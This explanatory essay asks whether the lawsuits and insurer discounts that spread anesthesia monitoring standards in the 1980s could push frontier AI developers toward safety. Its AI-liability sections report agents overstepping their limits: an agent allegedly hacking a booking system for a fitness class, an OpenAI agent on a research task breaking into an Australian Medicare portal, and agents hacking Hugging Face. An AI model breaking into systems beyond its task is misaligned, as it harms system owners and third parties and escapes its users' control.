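# Why the anesthesia route of lawsuits and insurers may not transfer to frontier AI developers

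## How did lawsuits and insurers come to enforce monitoring standards in anesthesia?

General anesthesia leaves a patient unconscious and often unable to breathe unaided, so the anesthesiologist, the physician in charge of it, has to keep the patient alive during surgery. In the 1970s and early 1980s, mistakes killed or brain-damaged patients who had come in healthy, and the resulting lawsuits were very expensive. Anesthesiologists responded by writing rules on how to monitor a patient during an operation. Harvard's hospitals adopted the first version in 1985, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA), the specialty's national body, adopted its own in 1986. Insurers then cut premiums for doctors who followed these monitoring standards, plaintiffs' experts cited them in court, and within a few years American anesthesiologists could hardly ignore them.

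Some people hope that lawsuits and insurers could enforce safety standards on frontier AI developers, as they did with monitoring standards in anesthesia. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They publish safety frameworks, which set out the severe risks they test for and what they will do at given levels of risk. Insurers and AI researchers have already drawn the comparison with anesthesia. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists the pooling of data from anesthesia lawsuits among the precedents that AI insurance should borrow from. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants the law to make developers carry liability insurance, but accepts in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that premiums are unlikely to reflect the most extreme risks.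 Schwarcz and Wolff are more doubtful in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). They also point out that California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes large AI companies report their risks and safeguards but, unlike a bill the governor had vetoed a year earlier, does not focus on making them liable for harm.

### Liability and insurance in plain terms

Tort liability is the duty to pay damages to people one has wrongfully injured. Private lawsuits enforce it: the injured person (the plaintiff) sues, and a court decides whether the defendant owes anything. In most such cases the plaintiff has to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. (Under strict liability, which the law reserves for certain activities and products, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful.)

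Courts decide whether a defendant acted reasonably by comparing their conduct with the standard of care. In *Washington v. Washington Hosp. Center* (1990), an anesthesia case, the D.C. Court of Appeals described that standard as what a reasonably prudent professional in the same specialty would have done in similar circumstances. A malpractice plaintiff has to establish the standard, then show that the defendant departed from it and that the departure caused the injury. All three usually require expert witnesses, because most jurors lack the medical knowledge to judge them unaided. Relying on experts is expensive and uncertain for both sides. A written rule from the profession itself can therefore matter a great deal, because the plaintiff's expert no longer has to persuade the jury from personal experience alone.

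Under liability insurance, the policyholder pays a yearly premium and the insurer promises to pay the damages that the policyholder comes to owe. The insurer therefore cares how often its customers injure people. If it charges too little for a risk, it loses money on claims, and if it charges too much, as Weil notes, it loses the customer. Over time it also builds up claims data, which record past injuries, their causes and what they cost. According to *How Liability Insurers Protect Patients and Improve Safety* (Baker and Silver, 2019), malpractice insurers use these data to look for the root causes of injuries, and they also inspect medical facilities and teach doctors how to manage their risks.

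But insurance can also make people less careful. A doctor whose insurer pays for mistakes has less to lose from making one, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists the main ways insurers counter it: leave the customer to pay part of each loss, base each customer's premium on that customer's risk, monitor behavior, refuse to cover anyone who won't follow certain practices, and refuse to pay a claim when the customer broke the terms of the policy. Insurance reduces harm on balance only if these measures outweigh the moral hazard, and they don't always. Trout cites cases in which insurers mostly coached customers on how not to get sued, or helped them hide damaging information, which lowers the insurer's costs without protecting the people at risk.

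So there was no guarantee, in 1980, that malpractice insurance would make anesthesia safer.

### From expensive claims to a written rule

Malpractice suits of every kind multiplied in the United States from the mid-1970s, and anesthesia accidents produced some of the most dramatic settlements and jury awards. A 1982 ABC television program, "The Deep Sleep", told viewers that 6,000 people would die or suffer brain damage. Eichhorn (2020), in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*, recalls how much this worried Ellison Pierce, a Harvard anesthesiologist who became president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) in 1984. Pierce was particularly concerned about misplaced breathing tubes. An anesthetist can accidentally put the tube into the esophagus, which leads to the stomach, instead of the windpipe. The patient then gets no oxygen and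 will die or suffer brain damage unless somebody notices within minutes.

Harvard's hospitals and doctors bought their malpractice insurance from the Controlled Risk Insurance Company (CRICO), a captive insurer, meaning one owned by those it insures (Pandya, Majid and Desai, *The Origins, Evolution, and Spread of Anesthesia Monitoring Standards*). Anesthesiologists made up 3% of the Harvard faculty but accounted for about 12% of CRICO's payouts. Harvard was not unusual in this. In a national study from the 1970s, anesthesia accounted for about 3.5% of malpractice claims and 11% of their cost (Pierce, *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining*). The average anesthesia claim cost roughly three times as much as the average malpractice claim because the injuries were so severe.

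In the mid-1980s James Holzer, then CRICO's director of loss prevention, implored the chiefs of anesthesia at the Harvard hospitals to deal with the causes of the claims. Jeffrey Cooper, a Harvard researcher on anesthesia accidents who was involved at the time, described the episode in a letter in PSQH, *CRICO's Patient Safety Leadership*. He recalled that insurers and physicians' organizations at the time generally met rising malpractice costs by defending cases hard and lobbying for laws to limit payouts. CRICO wanted to prevent the injuries instead, and the chiefs agreed to try.

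They appointed a committee with members from several of the hospitals, chaired by John Eichhorn, a Harvard anesthesiologist. CRICO opened its files on closed claims (cases already settled or decided), and the committee began by reviewing every anesthesia claim from the company's founding in 1976 to 1984. *APSF 2023 Pierce Memorial Lecture Relates Anesthesia Monitoring and Technology* (Eichhorn, 2024) reports that most of the catastrophes involved breathing problems that nobody had noticed in time. The committee concluded that anesthetists needed to watch their patients more closely, and that there should be a minimum standard for everyone.

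The modest minimum required an anesthetist to stay in the room throughout, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and keep the heart's electrical trace on display. Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1987), in a newsletter summary of their work, describe the core of the program as continuous monitoring of breathing and circulation, each by at least one method from a list. The rules also called for an alarm in case the ventilator came loose, an oxygen analyzer on every anesthesia machine and a way to take the patient's temperature. The rule about staying in the room was needed because, into the 1980s, some practitioners still left a patient on a ventilator while they took a break or fetched supplies.

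Most anesthesiologists already did most of this, which is partly why the committee chose it. According to Cooper's letter in PSQH, the members wanted rules that their colleagues would accept, to set a precedent for having safety requirements at all. The committee therefore did not require the pulse oximeter, a sensor (usually a clip on the finger) that measures the oxygen level in the blood. The members expected senior colleagues to resist it, and their disagreement over leaving it out nearly split them. The committee also did not require the capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath and so shows quickly whether the tube is in the windpipe.

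They insisted on calling the rules "standards", not "guidelines" or "recommendations", so that the legal consequences of ignoring them would be clear to every doctor. Eichhorn judged that if a doctor injured a patient while willfully departing from such a standard, the doctor's case would be "a guaranteed automatic loser" in court.

The nine Harvard hospitals adopted the standards on July 1, 1985. Adoption was quick, but accounts differ on how smoothly it went. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (*Journal of the American Medical Association*, August 1986) reports that the committee had expected resistance and seen none, while Eichhorn remembered four decades later that adoption took "some convincing". The committee also wrote that it hoped fewer injuries would help counter the "explosive" growth in anesthesia lawsuits and premiums.

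National adoption followed within sixteen months. The ASA had rejected the idea of formal published standards about ten years earlier, according to *Standards of Care and Capnography* (Cass, 1991). At Pierce's urging, it now set up a standards committee, and Eichhorn, the committee's secretary, brought the still unpublished Harvard text. This committee, too, started from injuries, reading case files from Harvard's insurer, the State of Washington and the ASA's own study of closed claims, according to the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF). The organizers feared that delegates would revolt, since physicians don't like being told what to do. But the ASA's House of Delegates passed the standards easily in October 1986, perhaps partly because the alternative looked worse. Thomas Hornbein, the anesthesiologist who summarized the Harvard paper for the newsletter, warned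 colleagues that outside forces might otherwise impose rules on them. The ASA's first version "encouraged" the pulse oximeter and the capnograph without requiring either. Pulse oximetry became compulsory in 1989, and capnography later.

### The insurers' discounts

Malpractice insurers set each specialty's premium by multiplying the premium of the cheapest group, usually family doctors who do no surgery, by a number called the relative rate. At CRICO, the relative rate for anesthesiologists fell from 5.0 to 3.0 in the years after the standards, and their premiums fell by 33% in 1989 alone. Holzer (1989), in *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses*, explained that the 33% included a cut that Harvard gave all specialties that year, so the relative rate better reflects the change specific to anesthesia. Eichhorn puts the drop in premiums for Harvard's anesthesiologists from 1986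 to 1991 at 66%.

The timing is worth noticing. Holzer described 1989 as the third year in a row in which CRICO had lowered the relative rate, which places the first cut around 1987, about two years after the hospitals adopted the rules. Cheaper insurance therefore can't be what persuaded them. What moved the chiefs was an insurer with a cost problem and a file of injuries that pointed to a cause, and the savings came afterwards, once the claims had improved. (CRICO did later use price as a lure. It now charges anesthesiologists who take part in simulator training and some briefer activities 35% less than those who don't, according to Cooper's letter.)

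Elsewhere in Massachusetts, the financial incentive came first. Many doctors outside Harvard bought insurance from the state-controlled Joint Underwriting Association (JUA). *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) describes in detail an agreement between the JUA and the Massachusetts Society of Anesthesiologists, which the state's insurance commissioner approved in 1987. Anesthesiologists who signed up promised always to follow the ASA standards and to use pulse oximetry and capnography where appropriate. In return, they got 20% off a policy that covered any injury occurring during the year, or 15% off one that covered only claims made during the year. Other specialties asked for similar deals, but only anesthesiology was accepted as a test group.

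The JUA also lowered the relative rate for those who kept to the agreement, in steps, from 5 to 3 by July 1990. This cut the yearly premium from $24,268 to $17,219, or to about $13,800 after the 20% discount. Between 1988 and 1989, the relative rate fell from 4 to 3.5, but the premium before the discount fell only from $20,210 to $20,088 because the base premium for all doctors had gone up.

The JUA moved ahead of the profession. It was already paying doctors to use the two devices in 1987, when the ASA only encouraged them. Within six months of the agreement, 97% of the anesthesiologists it insured had both, according to Cass, who ran the JUA's risk management. Insurers in other states copied the idea with variations. One in Texas began with a 6% discount in 1987 and had raised it to 25% by 1990, and one in Louisiana went from voluntary use of pulse oximeters to requiring them. The experience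 of the Colorado Physicians Insurance Company suggests that discounts were not the only cause of improvement. It neither enforced nor rewarded its safety guidelines, yet Turpin reports that its anesthesia claims and premiums also fell.

Researchers dispute how much the standards themselves reduced deaths. Eichhorn credits them with nearly ending catastrophic accidents at Harvard, but Islam and Auerbach note in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* that the drop in accidents there was not statistically significant. In *Anesthesia safety*, Lagasse found too little evidence that anesthesia deaths had fallen at all.

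### A verdict over a missing monitor

The best-known case involved the capnograph, a device that neither set of standards yet required. In November 1987 a healthy 36-year-old woman had elective surgery at the Washington Hospital Center. A nurse anesthetist put in the breathing tube, and the supervising anesthesiologist checked it in the traditional way, by watching the chest rise and listening for breath sounds. About five minutes later the surgeon noticed that the patient's blood was dark. Her heart stopped, and although the team revived her, she had permanent, catastrophic brain damage. Her family's lawyers argued that the tube had gone into the esophagus and that a capnograph would have shown this in time. The nurse, the anesthesiologist and their insurer settled in the middle of the trial, so the jury decided only the claim against the hospital, for not supplying a capnograph. It awarded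 the patient $4.586 million.

The hospital appealed on the ground that the plaintiffs had never properly established a standard of care. The plaintiffs' expert couldn't say how many hospitals owned capnographs in 1987. He relied on his own experience, the Harvard article and the ASA standards, according to a case brief of *Washington v. Washington Hospital Center*. The Harvard article called carbon dioxide monitoring an "emerging standard", and the ASA standards "encouraged" it. The hospital's own chairman of anesthesiology had earlier requested capnographs on a form stating that without them the hospital would fail to meet the national standard of care, but he testified at trial that no such standard existed at the time. The D.C. Court of Appeals upheld the verdict in 1990.

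This case is evidence both for and against Eichhorn's view that a doctor who broke the standards would lose automatically. The plaintiffs still needed an expert, a jury and an appeal to win. But the hospital lost over equipment that the profession had only recommended, and a defendant who had skipped something the standards required would have been in a much weaker position. Hospitals had reason to take such recommendations seriously even before anybody sued. The anesthesia chiefs of 13 hospitals in northern Connecticut agreed on a common monitoring policy in November 1985. A year later, Cass recounts, they found it easier to get their administrators to buy the equipment. New Jersey enforced monitoring through ordinary regulation, making capnography under general anesthesia a condition of a hospital's license and giving hospitals six months to comply.

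### The six links

Lawsuits and insurers changed anesthesia through a chain of conditions, each of which could have been missing.

1. Traceable injury. The harm appeared within minutes, in one room, to a patient whose caregivers were all known by name. A lawyer could tell a jury who had done what. If victims can't do this they can't sue successfully, and the insurer has no claims to worry about.

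2. Claims data. CRICO held nine years of files on a single specialty, and the same failure kept turning up in them. The committee could work out from past cases what to require.

3. An agreed standard. Most anesthesiologists already followed most of the rules, and their national society endorsed them. That gave experts something to cite other than their own opinion.

4. A cheap and checkable safeguard. The Harvard committee judged its standards affordable in any setting, and it is not hard to find out whether a hospital owns a monitor or whether an anesthetist left the room. An insurer can hardly give a discount for care that it has no way to verify.

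5. A defendant who can pay. Damages deter only to the extent that the defendant, or its insurer, will really have to hand over the money. A few million dollars is a painful sum for a large hospital but presumably not a ruinous one. Lawyers call a defendant who could not pay the full award judgment-proof, and the part it could never pay gives it no reason to be careful.

6. An insurer with leverage. Holzer could get the department chiefs to listen, helped by the fact that CRICO belonged to the institutions it insured, and the JUA could take thousands of dollars a year off a doctor's premium. Without some hold of this kind over its customers, an insurer that knows exactly which precautions work can do little more than recommend them.

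## Can an injured person trace the harm to an AI developer?

In anesthesia, an injured patient's family could usually find out whom to sue. The anesthetist looked after one patient at a time and kept a written record. If the breathing tube came loose from the ventilator, the patient ran short of oxygen, which doctors knew could damage the brain. Many of these patients had been healthy beforehand, so there were few other explanations for the damage. In the *Washington* case, the family's lawyers could therefore concentrate on whether the hospital should have supplied a capnograph.

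Someone harmed through an AI model may have none of the advantages an anesthesia patient has in tracing an injury. The model runs in a distant data center, and the victim may never have used it. A user, a company that built a product on the model, or a criminal often stands between the victim and the developer. If anybody kept a record of what the model did, the victim probably doesn't have it.

### What the plaintiff has to prove

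Besides the injury itself, a negligence plaintiff has to prove duty, breach, cause in fact and proximate cause.

Duty is probably the easiest element to establish. American law already requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). A company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even if that person is not a customer. It is less clear how much a developer must do to stop other people from causing harm with its model. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, called that question unsettled in an interview for Eastland's *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026).

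Breach means that the developer failed to take reasonable care. This is hard to prove while the industry's norms are still forming, and harder when the developer holds the evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety laws, calls proving negligence an "impossible burden" for victims, because only the developers can see how they designed and trained their models.

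Cause in fact means that the injury would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine. The plaintiff has to show that reasonable safeguards would have stopped this criminal, not just that the criminal used the model. The developer will answer that the criminal could have written the worm anyway, switched to a rival's model, or downloaded an open one and removed its safeguards. Van der Merwe and colleagues use a similar worm as an example of plausible liability, but they stipulate that the criminal could not have made it without the model and that good safeguards would have prevented it. In a real trial, the two sides would probably fight hardest over those two assumptions.

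Proximate cause is the legal limit on which injuries a defendant is responsible for. A court may accept that carelessness led to an injury and still refuse damages because the connection is too remote. The usual test is whether the defendant could have foreseen the injury. If a third party misused the product in a way nobody could have foreseen, courts tend to treat the misuse as an "intervening cause" that frees the defendant from liability.

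Many developers have partly undercut their own defense by publicly acknowledging that people could misuse their models in serious ways. A company that has published a safety framework about hacking can hardly call hacking unforeseeable. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that foreseeability is a flexible concept. Some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, partly because the judges thought such liability would be bad for society. Courts in other states have treated gun makers differently, and the same could happen with AI, so the outcome may depend on where the victim sues.

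Blame can also be hard to assign when the user meant no harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, such as operating websites) to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else from the class. The person who lost the place could accuse the user of giving the agent too much freedom, or the developer of releasing an agent that breaks into websites. If one company had customized the agent and another had hosted it, there would be four possible defendants, each with a reason to blame the others.

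Someone may still have to pay, since courts can divide responsibility. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that frontier developers are often best placed to bear most of it, with a share for the companies that host and deploy the models. But contracts may shift the burden away from developers. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers use contracts with business customers to push liability onto smaller firms, which have little ability to test or fix the model. Such a contract would not normally bind an injured person who didn't sign it, but it can determine which company ultimately pays. If the small firm pays, the developer has less reason to make the model safer.

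### A stolen password and a hacked portal

How much these problems matter depends on the case. Van der Merwe and colleagues mention a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim sees that her money is gone, but she may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which developer to sue.

Suppose the police catch the thief and find out which model he used. She would still need to know what he asked it and what it answered. The developer may have kept those records, but if the thief ran an open model on his own computer, it never had them. Then she would have to prove that a reasonable safeguard would have stopped him, all for a loss of perhaps a few thousand dollars. Few lawyers would take the case. The developer pays nothing, and its insurer never hears of the theft. A model could contribute to thousands of such thefts without causing a single lawsuit against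 the company that trained it. (Families who sue over chatbot conversations are in a better position, because they can often find the transcripts.)

The breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 is close to the opposite case. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Portal, which belongs to the country's public health insurance system, and reached both public and non-public files. The agent was working on a health research task at the time, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) adds that the incident may have compromised three other government systems.

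Here the victim knows whose agent caused the harm, and no criminal intervened. OpenAI would also have trouble arguing that the harm was unforeseeable. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues had already described a hypothetical model that is given a harmless goal, such as making money, and hacks into bank accounts to achieve it. They thought the developer could plausibly be liable under existing law. The Medicare portal was not the only target. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes how a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

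Anesthesia injuries were traceable and expensive. The Medicare portal breach was also traceable, but a lawsuit over it would probably not be worth much. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called its direct effects minor. Negligence law mainly covers bodily injury and property damage, and it isn't obvious that reading non-public files counts as either.

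Even the tracing depended on OpenAI, which took months to disclose the breach. Albanese said this was "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). The Australian government may have caused some of the delay, since emails and texts found by Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reveal delays there too. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI has not said whether it told the European Union's AI Office about the breach, and that it did not report another incident in May. The surgeon in the *Washington* case could see that something was wrong without the anesthetist's help. But the victims of an AI agent may have to rely on the company they would be suing, and negligence law gives that company a reason to keep quiet. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that developers will avoid investigating or documenting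 risks, in case the documents later help a plaintiff.

A catastrophe might be easier to trace than a stolen password because governments would put far more effort into the investigation. But if a terrorist group had used a model to plan an attack, investigators would have to recover the group's conversations with the model, and the victims' lawyers would still face the arguments about cause in fact and intervening criminals.

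### Who pays for a rogue agent in late 2026?

American courts have barely begun to answer this question. Eastland found few precedents on who owes damages when an agent goes rogue, or on how careful a developer has to be. Criminal law may not help much either, because the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, and in cases like the fitness class, neither the user nor the developer may have intended a hack. Weil, the law professor who favors compulsory insurance, warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). Under negligence law too, the victim bears the loss if the developer and the user both took reasonable care and the agent still caused harm.

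The Trump administration nevertheless prefers existing liability law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, has made a similar argument. On October 9, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and threatened unspecified consequences if they didn't.

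Taken literally, Bessent's sentence describes strict liability, which existing law mostly doesn't impose on AI developers. Courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, but they rarely add to the list. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to add AI, at least if they see it as socially useful.

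A draft bill in the House would come much closer to what Bessent described. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) as a discussion draft on October 7, 2026. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm done by their agents, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc reports, so a plaintiff would no longer have to prove breach.

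Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, focused more narrowly on hacking. Their bill would make both the developers and the operators of agents liable for it under criminal and civil law, as Graham reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Developers would be liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Announcing the plan, Hawley spoke of liability for reckless design by AI companies and reckless deployment by users, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill would establish in principle that both can be liable, but a jury would still have to decide what was reckless or reasonable.

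An older Senate proposal, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, deals more directly with companies that deploy AI systems. Developers would be liable for defective designs and for failing to warn of dangers. A deploying company would be liable if it had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* says the bill would also let courts infer that a defect caused the harm without proof of a specific defect. A bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would instead give developers immunity when licensed professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their products, provided that the developers publish key design specifications, according to PYMNTS.

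In November 2026, Anthropic asked for mandatory checks on AI (Sellers, *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, 2026). These rules would apply before anyone gets hurt, but they could also help plaintiffs. Courts often treat violating a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if lawmakers wrote the statute to prevent that kind of harm.

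Some lawyers think existing tort law can already handle most claims against AI developers. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate in September that judges have applied old principles to new situations for centuries. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm sues AI companies, also believes existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can address much of the harm. Plaintiffs may not need to understand how the model works. Lior argues that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone, without examining the software. Calo thinks negligence law can push AI companies toward better testing, much as it has in computer security.

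These arguments are fairly convincing for cases like the driverless car, where everyone can see what happened and who made the machine, but they are weaker elsewhere. Ohm himself urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues also note that years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and that most viable claims settle, which leaves no precedent for the next victim. They conclude that tort law is useful alongside regulation but is a poor substitute for it.

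Strict liability would solve only part of this problem. It would help a victim who knows which agent hurt her but can't prove that anyone was careless. The woman with the stolen password would be no better off, because she would still need evidence that a model was involved and whose it was.

*House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a bill that might produce some evidence, though it is not primarily about liability. Companies would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including telemetry (data on what the system did) and weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). This is the closest proposal in Congress to a requirement to keep something like the anesthetist's chart. But anesthetists keep a chart for every patient, including those who wake up unharmed, while developers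 would have to report only certain incidents, and only if they noticed them.

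## Is there enough claims data to show which AI safeguards work?

Even if a victim traces an injury to an AI developer and gets paid, an insurer learns little from one claim. Like CRICO, Harvard's insurer, an insurer of AI developers would want claims data to decide which safeguards to demand, and it would also need the data to set a price. Choosing a safeguard can take very little data, as it did in anesthesia, but setting a price takes far more.

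### What the anesthesia files contained

Islam and Auerbach report that Eichhorn later counted 11 major accidents caused by anesthesia alone in more than a million cases at the nine Harvard hospitals between 1976 and 1988. Eight were judged preventable because the patient had not been ventilated or had not received enough oxygen. Only one of the 11 happened after the hospitals adopted the monitoring standards in mid-1985.

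At roughly one accident per 90,000 operations, an anesthesiologist could easily go a whole career without one, but insurers saw them much more often. CRICO saw almost one a year. The JUA, which insured doctors outside Harvard, saw far more. According to Pierce, it had 27 major claims for injuries from lack of oxygen in the 18 months to the end of 1986, and none in 1988.

Smaller payouts were even more common. *Anesthetic mishaps and the cost of monitoring* (Whitcher, Ream and colleagues, 1988) estimated from insurance data that insurers paid about 1.5 claims per 10,000 anesthetics, or about 150 per million. If the injuries are independent of each other, the count typically varies by about the square root of the expected number, here about 12. An insurer that expects 150 claims, give or take 12, can set a sensible premium. If the count fell to 100 after a new rule, the insurer could be confident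 that the drop was not just chance.

Harvard's 11 accidents were too few to show whether the standards worked. About a quarter of the million operations came after the standards, going by Pierce's figure of some 280,000 anesthetics since August 1985. If the standards had made no difference, about three of the 11 accidents should have fallen in that period, and chance alone would have produced one or none perhaps 15–20% of the time. The JUA's fall from 27 claims to zero is much too large to be luck, but other things had changed besides the standards. Pierce gave the standards much of the credit but also mentioned better training and more qualified practitioners.

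A much larger collection of claims came from the ASA's Closed Claims Project, set up in 1984 to study the files of malpractice insurers across the country. For *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989), anesthesiologists reviewed 1,175 claims from 17 insurers. They had enough information to assess 1,097 of them, and judged that additional monitors would have prevented the injury in 31.5%, or about 350. These injuries were more severe than the others, with death as the median outcome, and cost 11 times as much. The reviewers thought that a pulse oximeter and a capnograph together could have prevented 93% of these preventable injuries.

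This is very clear advice for an insurer, but the reviewers who gave it already knew how each case had ended. OpenAnesthesia's *ASA Closed Claims* lists other weaknesses. Nobody knows how many anesthetics the insured doctors gave, so the project can't calculate a rate of injury. Many injured patients never file a claim, and some patients with little or no injury do. The records also can't establish cause and effect.

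A randomized trial could in principle show whether a safeguard works, and researchers ran one on pulse oximetry with 20,802 surgical patients. Islam and Auerbach report that it found no difference in hospital deaths or complications, although the oximeters did help staff catch more episodes of low oxygen. This doesn't show that oximeters are useless. At Whitcher's rate, 20,802 operations would lead to about three paid claims, so even a trial of this size had little chance of detecting a drop in claims.

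Claims data therefore never proved the monitors' effectiveness the way a good trial proves a drug's. They showed how patients were dying, and the remedy was close to common sense. The Harvard committee could justify a rule with about a dozen well-reconstructed accidents because most had the same cause. It would be unfair to demand more than this from AI data before requiring a safeguard.

### Learning from accidents that almost happened

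Cooper, the Harvard accident researcher, had found a richer source of data before the committee met. He collected "critical incidents", which APSF's *From the Literature* describes as events that will probably injure the patient unless somebody notices and corrects them. For *Preventable anesthesia mishaps* (1978), his team interviewed 47 anesthesiologists at one teaching hospital, who described 359 preventable incidents. Most involved human error, and loose breathing circuits came up often. *An analysis of major errors and equipment failures in anesthesia management* (Cooper, Newbower and Kitz, 1984) covered more than 1,000 incidents, collected through interviews with 139 anesthesiologists, residents and nurse-anesthetists.

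Forty-seven interviews produced over thirty times as many cases as there were major accidents at nine hospitals in more than a decade. Studying near misses works only if they start in the same way as disasters. In anesthesia they do. A tube that someone reconnects after ten seconds came loose in the same way as one that nobody noticed. The incidents also showed that inattention was to blame less often than people had thought. In at least a third of the incidents that Cooper's group studied, the person was paying attention but made some other kind of mental error.

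### What a clean record is worth

Frontier AI developers have not yet caused a catastrophe, meaning the loss of many lives or of billions of dollars in a single event. An insurer can learn little from this.

If five developers each operate for four years without a catastrophe, their combined record is 20 developer-years. If each has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in any given year, and the years are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^20. Statisticians commonly rule out values of *p* that would give the observed record less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)^20 equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 14%, so the clean record rules out only values higher than that. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit on the probability of something that has not happened in *n* tries at about 3/*n*, which here is 3/20, or 15%.

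So the clean record is consistent with any yearly rate up to about 15% per developer. The fair premium, before the insurer adds its costs and profit, is the probability of the loss times its size. For a $20 billion catastrophe, that could be anywhere from almost nothing to about $3 billion a year per developer.

| Yearly probability per developer | Chance of 20 clean developer-years | Fair yearly premium for a $20 billion loss |
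|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.8% | $2 million |
| 1% | 82% | $200 million |
| 10% | 12% | $2 billion |

The record is some evidence for the lower rate, since it is about eight times as likely at 0.01% as at 10%. An insurer that began by thinking those two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a probability of about 11%. Its fair premium would still be about $220 million, nearly all of it because of that 11% chance. The premium therefore depends mostly on what the insurer believed before it looked at any data. Waiting won't help much either, because bringing the upper limit down to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean developer-years, or 600 years with five developers.

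Even this calculation overstates what the data can show. It treats the developers as independent, although they use similar methods and could make the same mistake. It also assumes that a year with few or no claims in 2023 is evidence about the much more capable models of 2026.

### The claims history of driverless cars

AI does have some claims history. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has an unusually good one for a new technology.

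Waymo (2024) worked with Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, to compare the liability claims against its cars with those against human drivers. The human baseline came from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Waymo's cars had driven 25.3 million miles without a driver in four cities between 2018 and July 2024. They drew nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, while NBC Bay Area reports that human drivers would have been expected to draw 78 and 26. Two is a tiny number, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. If the true expected number of injury claims were as high as seven, it would still be far below 26. (Both injury claims were still open at the time. Waymo's head of risk and insurance also pointed out that insurers sometimes pay for reasons other than fault.)

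Researchers outside Waymo have reached a similar result with different data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) used the crash reports that federal rules require of driverless-car companies. It excluded about a quarter of them, for example because the automation was switched off or there had been no real crash. The researchers then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 public-road crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The difference was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and Waymo did 4% worse in Austin, where the sample was small.

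More recent figures from Waymo cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026. They show 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about three instead of 58).

This is enough to say that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the kinds of roads where they have driven, but insurers still find it hard to set premiums for them. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, a trade association for insurers, wants credible data on how often losses happen, what causes them and what they cost before its members charge different rates for automated miles.

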